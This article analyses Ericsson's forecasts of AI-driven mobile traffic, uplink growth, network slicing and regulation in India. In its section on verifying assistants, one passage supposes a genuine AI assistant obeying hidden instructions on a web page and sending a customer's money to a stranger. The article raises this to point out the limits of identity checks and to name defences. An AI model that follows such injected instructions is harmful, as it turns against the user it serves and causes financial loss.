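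The measurement is also a poor basis for predicting 2030. AI's share of total traffic will be about 0.9 percent in mid-2030 if it keeps gaining a quarter of a percentage point every 18 months, but about 19 percent if it keeps multiplying by five in the same interval.

The operator is in an "advanced market", according to EconoTimes' *Ericsson Flags Rising GenAI Traffic as 5G Subscriptions Surpass 3.4 Billion* (2026), and Ericsson warns against assuming the same growth elsewhere. AI's share of mobile traffic could be lower in India because Indians watch so much video on their phones. It could also be higher if Indians do speak to AI services and show them pictures more often than other people.

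Ericsson probably misses some AI traffic. For a similar measurement, Ericsson (2025) counted only traffic it could clearly identify, from apps such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Canva. A spoken question to an ordinary search engine, or a picture sent to an assistant inside a messaging app, would be hard to separate from the service's other traffic. Such uses may explain much of India's 22 percent, so the same method could miss a lot of AI traffic there.

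### Uploads are growing, but not because of AI

Ericsson measured traffic on 55 operators' networks in 2025, and uploads grew faster than downloads at 43 of them. At 17, uploads grew more than 1.5 times as fast. This evidence is much broader than the measurement of AI apps, so the claim that traffic is becoming more upload-heavy is fairly well supported.

AI can't have caused much of the growth in uploads, though, if it produced well under 1 percent of them in 2025, as it did on the one network with published figures. Ericsson itself names higher-resolution video calls, the short clips and live streams that people post, and automatic photo backups to cloud storage as sources of the growth. Ericsson's *Short-form dominates video traffic* (2025) found a similar pattern on four European networks, where cloud storage and communication services made up a larger share of uploads than of downloads.

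Even if uploads grow faster than downloads, their share of traffic rises slowly. If uploads start at 10 percent of traffic and grow by 30 percent a year while downloads grow by 20 percent, uploads will be only about 15 percent of traffic after six years. However, their volume will have grown almost fivefold, and the load on a network's uplink depends on that volume rather than on uploads' share of traffic.

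### Scenarios for 2031

The claim that AI could triple uplink traffic comes from a simulation. Ericsson modelled a typical city area with 1,155 subscribers per square kilometre and varied how many people use AI and on which devices.

| Scenario | AI use in 2031 | Uplink traffic compared with 2025 | Growth per year | AI's share of the growth in total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Limited, mostly on phones | About 2 times | 12% | Not given |
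| Medium | Common on phones, with some use of smart glasses | About 3 times | 20% | 8% |
| High | Widespread on phones and glasses | About 5 times | 31% | 20% |

Uplink traffic roughly doubles even in the moderate scenario, where AI adds little, so AI causes only about half of the increase in the medium scenario. Downloads still exceed uploads in all three scenarios.

The medium scenario assumes that 43 percent of subscribers use an AI assistant on their phones for ten minutes a day. The projection for India happens to be the same number, but Ericsson published the scenario's figure four months earlier, for a generic city, and it covers any use of an assistant on a phone. The two figures support each other only if the 43 percent in India will use AI as the simulation assumes.

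That is doubtful. Ericsson assumes that uploads average 1.5 megabits per second across all the applications in the model. At that rate, ten minutes of use a day comes to 3.4 gigabytes a month, in the middle of the range for live video in the example above. People who only speak to an assistant would send about a fiftieth as much. A city where 43 percent of people speak to AI every day could therefore stay close to the moderate scenario.

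Phones produce about half of the AI uploads in the medium scenario, if every application sends at the average rate. Smart glasses produce almost a quarter, and connected cameras, AI companions and cloud gaming produce the rest. The weakest assumption is that 7 percent of subscribers will have smart glasses. Manufacturers shipped about 10 million pairs worldwide in 2025, or one for every 750 smartphone subscriptions. Analysts expect shipments to double or triple in 2026, so 7 percent is possible, but Ericsson's 2019 traffic forecast was too high partly because augmented-reality devices sold slowly.

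Press coverage has favoured the larger numbers. The summary at the top of Meta's article puts growth in urban uplink traffic at up to fivefold, which matches the high scenario. *Ericsson sees six-fold jump in uplink demand* (Blackman, 2026), published a week before the Indian figures came out, gave a higher number. If an operator planned for a sixfold increase and traffic only doubled, it would have three times the uplink capacity it needed.

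### Bursts in crowded places

In its Thai release, Ericsson predicts sudden peaks in demand, especially in dense parts of cities such as Bangkok. In its June 2026 report, the company warns against using a region's average growth to estimate the daily peak in one area. It says demand in dense city locations can be up to 1,000 times that in the countryside.

In Ericsson's medium scenario, about 500 of the 1,155 subscribers in a square kilometre use AI on their phones for ten minutes a day. If a tenth of that use falls in the busiest hour, about eight people are sending data at any moment in that hour, and together they need 12 megabits per second. A city network should manage that easily. But if a hundred people in one railway station turn on live video at once, they need 150 megabits per second in a much smaller area, and few networks have that much spare uplink capacity there. Indian cities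 are also denser than the simulated one. Delhi had more than 11,000 people per square kilometre at the 2011 census, and although several operators share them, each operator's customers are still packed closely together.

This part of the argument is plausible but lacks measurements. The November report gives AI's share of traffic over a whole week, which doesn't show whether people send pictures to AI services in bursts or throughout the day.

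Uploads are hard to speed up because a phone transmits with about a fifth of a watt, while a base station can use hundreds of watts. A phone at the edge of a cell may therefore download well but upload badly. Operators usually plan their networks so that 95 percent of users get adequate service. Ericsson finds that users at the edge of a cell already get very low upload speeds on many operators' networks.

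On many 5G frequencies, including the main band in India, uploads and downloads also take turns. A common schedule gives downloads four time slots for every one given to uploads. Neighbouring cells have to keep the same schedule to avoid interference, so an operator can't give uploads more time at just one busy station. This concern is IEEE Techblog's own. Ericsson's proposals concentrate on lower frequencies, where uploads have a separate channel.

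Ericsson recommends starting with software on existing equipment, then adding radios with more antennas, and later more sites and frequencies. It argues that even advanced features won't provide enough uplink capacity for future services once they are widely used. The chart behind this claim has no numbers on its axes, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall would be or when it would begin.

Better software would postpone some purchases. Ericsson's technology chief, Erik Ekudden, has put the gains from its first AI models for radio networks at 20 to 25 percent on existing hardware, although IEEE Techblog found a figure of about 10 percent for one such feature. If uplink capacity rose by 25 percent, the gain would last a little over a year in the medium scenario, where uplink traffic grows by 20 percent a year, and about two years in the moderate scenario.

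### AI super users

Ericsson expects a minority of people, the AI super users, to create most of the demand. Their share of AI activity would rise from 35 percent today to more than 80 percent by 2030, while their share of consumers would grow from about 10 percent to 30 percent. Neither Business Standard nor the Thai release gives the number of hours or requests that qualifies someone as a super user.

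If super users are a share $u$ of all consumers and account for a share $a$ of all AI activity, the average super user's activity is

$$\frac{a/u}{(1-a)/(1-u)}$$

times that of the average person outside the group. Today this is $(0.35/0.10) \div (0.65/0.90)$, or about 5. In 2030 it would be $(0.80/0.30) \div (0.20/0.70)$, or about 9.

These ratios make super users look more unusual than they are, because the other 90 percent include everyone who never uses AI. About half of smartphone users worldwide use AI daily. If daily users account for all AI activity, a super user is about twice as active as other daily users today. With two in three people using AI daily in 2030, a super user would be about five times as active.

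People outside the super-user group account for 65 percent of AI activity today, and under the projection they would account for less than 20 percent in 2030. Unless total AI activity grew at least two and a half times, the average person outside the group would use AI less than now. Such a decline is quite possible, since many of the keenest people would have become super-users by then, leaving lighter users behind.

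Ericsson's "activity" differs from traffic. Someone who types to a chatbot for five hours a day may be among the most active users and still send less data than someone who shows it live video for one minute. For network planning, the share of super users who use video matters more than super users' share of activity.

### Whether faster networks mean faster AI

According to Ericsson, response time affects super users' satisfaction with their network 2.5 times as much as it affects average users'. In Thailand the figure is 3.4. Such results usually come from a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much satisfaction changes with people's ratings of speed, coverage, response time and other factors. For example, if a one-point higher rating for response time goes with 0.1 points more satisfaction for an average user, a ratio of 2.5 means it goes with 0.25 points more for a super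 user.

Super users don't necessarily need responses 2.5 times as fast, and response time may matter less to them than coverage or price. The figure is also a correlation, and someone who waits a long time for an AI answer may blame the network for a delay in a data centre.

How much of the delay an operator could remove depends on what the person sends. Ericsson doesn't say in its releases how much of the delay comes from the network and how much from the AI service, so the times in this table are assumptions.

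| Request | Network | AI service | Network's share of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken question, good connection | 0.05 seconds | 1 second | 5% |
| Spoken question, congested cell | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 33% |
| 3-megabyte photograph, uplink of 10 megabits per second | 2.4 seconds | 2 seconds | 55% |
| Same photograph, uplink of 1 megabit per second | 24 seconds | 2 seconds | 92% |

When a user has a good connection, the mobile operator can do almost nothing to make spoken answers faster, but AI companies can do much more. In May 2024, OpenAI cut the average delay in ChatGPT's voice conversations from several seconds to about a third of a second by introducing a new model, GPT-4o, without any change to mobile networks. A model that reasons at length before answering can add many seconds of delay.

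A slow uplink can easily be the main cause of delay for photographs and video. Apps reduce the problem by shrinking pictures before sending them. At half a megabyte, the photograph in the last row would take 4 seconds to send instead of 24, though the network would still account for two-thirds of the wait. Ericsson's case for faster response is therefore strong for people who send pictures over poor connections, but weak for people who type or speak where coverage is decent.

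Live conversation with an AI assistant is an intermediate case. It needs little data, but people talk over the assistant when the delay jumps between 50 and 500 milliseconds. An operator can help by keeping the delay steady when a cell is busy.

### AI agents

Agentic AI could increase or reduce the load on mobile networks as its use spreads from 4 percent of smartphone users to the 38 percent projected for 2030. People expect agentic AI to save them about an hour of screen time a day (1.3 hours in Thailand).

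Spending an hour less on the phone each day could reduce data use. If the average Indian user spends five hours a day on the phone and uses 37 gigabytes a month, each daily hour accounts for about 7.4 gigabytes a month. Saving an hour a day would offset ten minutes of daily live video at the highest rate in the earlier example. But it would reduce downloads, which networks already handle well, and people may simply watch more video in the time they save. The hour an agent saves on bookings and price comparisons also probably uses less data than an average hour.

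An agent that compares flights usually does its browsing in a data centre, so the phone sends an instruction and receives a result. This uses less mobile data than opening ten travel sites by hand. Ericsson's argument depends on agents that work differently. RCR Wireless News reports that Ericsson distinguishes "on-demand" agents, which respond to requests, from "always-on" agents, which act on their own initiative and use more resources.

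Ericsson expects some always-on agents to stream information about their surroundings continuously, at rates from a few hundred kilobits to several megabits per second. Even at 300 kilobits per second, a device would send 97 gigabytes a month, more than two and a half times what the average Indian smartphone now uses in total. Few batteries or data plans would allow that. In its medium scenario, Ericsson assumes much lower use, with 1 percent of subscribers using AI companions for an hour a day.

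An agent that has to ask its user to approve a payment needs a dependable connection, even if it sends little data. This supports Ericsson's point about reliability, but an ordinary connection with good coverage would be enough for most such tasks.

### Who should verify an assistant

Business Standard reports that more than half of daily AI users seriously worry about fake or hacked assistants, and that respondents trusted telecom operators most to verify an assistant's identity. Ericsson treats this as a business opportunity for operators, which could sell identity checks together with connections.

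Operators know which SIM card is in a phone, and in India they must check a customer's identity before activating the card. A bank could ask the operator whether a request from an assistant comes from its customer's phone. The banks themselves and the government's Aadhaar identity system are also candidates for this role, and the value of the operators' first place depends on which alternatives ConsumerLab listed. Operators could come first with 25 percent if five others split the rest evenly.

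An identity check would also help more against fake assistants than hacked ones. Suppose a genuine assistant reads a web page with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger, and obeys them. The request comes from the customer's own phone and assistant, so it passes the check. Preventing this is mainly up to the AI company and the bank, which can make models safer, limit spending and ask the customer to confirm any large payment.

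### Network slicing in India

Network slicing is the part of Ericsson's advice that operators could charge extra for. An operator sets up a virtual network with its own rules, and the phone sends some or all of its traffic there. When the cell is busy, that traffic can go first or keep a minimum speed. In a trial at a sporting event in 2026, the Japanese operator SoftBank ran five slices at once on the same equipment.

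Slicing divides capacity without adding any. Suppose a cell can receive 100 megabits per second and a hundred people are uploading, so each gets 1. If ten of them pay for a guaranteed 3 megabits per second, the other ninety share the remaining 70 and get less than 0.8 each. This may be a sensible trade when ten people are on live video and the rest are backing up photos. If most of the hundred want live video, only more capacity will help.

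infoWire.pl reports that Ericsson counted 106 commercial offers based on network slicing in November 2026, up from 65 a year earlier. The offers came from 46 of the roughly 390 operators that sell 5G. Slicing generally needs 5G standalone, which doesn't rely on the older 4G core. Almost 100 operators have introduced 5G standalone.

Ericsson has become less optimistic about how fast customers will move to 5G standalone. In June 2026, partly because of slower growth in India, it lowered its forecast to 3.9 billion subscriptions worldwide by the end of 2031. The November report forecasts even fewer, 3.8 billion, by the end of 2032.

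5G already reaches at least 90 percent of India's population, so coverage isn't the main obstacle. But at the end of 2025, 5G accounted for only 35 percent of mobile subscriptions in the India region, compared with 46 percent for 4G. Ericsson expects 5G to keep growing, and Technuter's *Ericsson Mobility Report November 2026* (2026) gives a forecast of 1.2 billion subscriptions for India. On the network where Ericsson measured AI traffic, 55 percent of that traffic still ran over 4G and would not have benefited from a 5G slice.

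Ericsson's traffic forecast for India doesn't depend on an AI boom. Average use per smartphone rises from 37 gigabytes a month in 2025 to 70 in 2031, or 11 percent a year. The November report extends this to 77 gigabytes in 2032, at about the same growth rate. Video made up about three-quarters of mobile traffic worldwide at the end of 2025. But Ericsson lists multimodal AI among the things that could push traffic beyond its forecast.

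India got its first service based on network slicing only recently. Ericsson's June report mentions one for postpaid 5G customers without naming the operator, though Airtel's paid priority service fits the description. About nine in ten mobile customers in India are on prepaid plans, so only a small minority of Indians could buy such a service.

Paid priority also revives a regulatory question from 2020. In July of that year, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India told Airtel and its rival Vodafone Idea to suspend plans that promised higher-paying customers priority or faster speeds on 4G. It wanted to know whether other customers would get worse service. Slicing lets operators address that concern better than they could then, because they can limit how much capacity priority customers take, but in a full cell those customers still take capacity from everyone else.

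India's net neutrality rules, which the government adopted in 2018, also forbid operators to speed up or slow down particular content. They make an exception for specialised services that need assured quality and don't harm ordinary internet access. A plan that gives priority to everything a customer does is easier to defend under these rules than one that favours a single AI assistant. For example, if Jio gave Gemini a faster network slice than ChatGPT, it would be favouring Google, whose AI subscription it already gives away.

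It is also unclear how much customers would pay. Computer Weekly's *GenAI apps boost interest in differentiated 5G connectivity* reports that ConsumerLab's 2024 research suggested plans with assured performance could raise operators' revenue per 5G user by 5 to 12 percent. Airtel earned roughly 250 rupees a month per mobile customer in late 2025, so the increase would be 12 to 30 rupees a month for an average customer.
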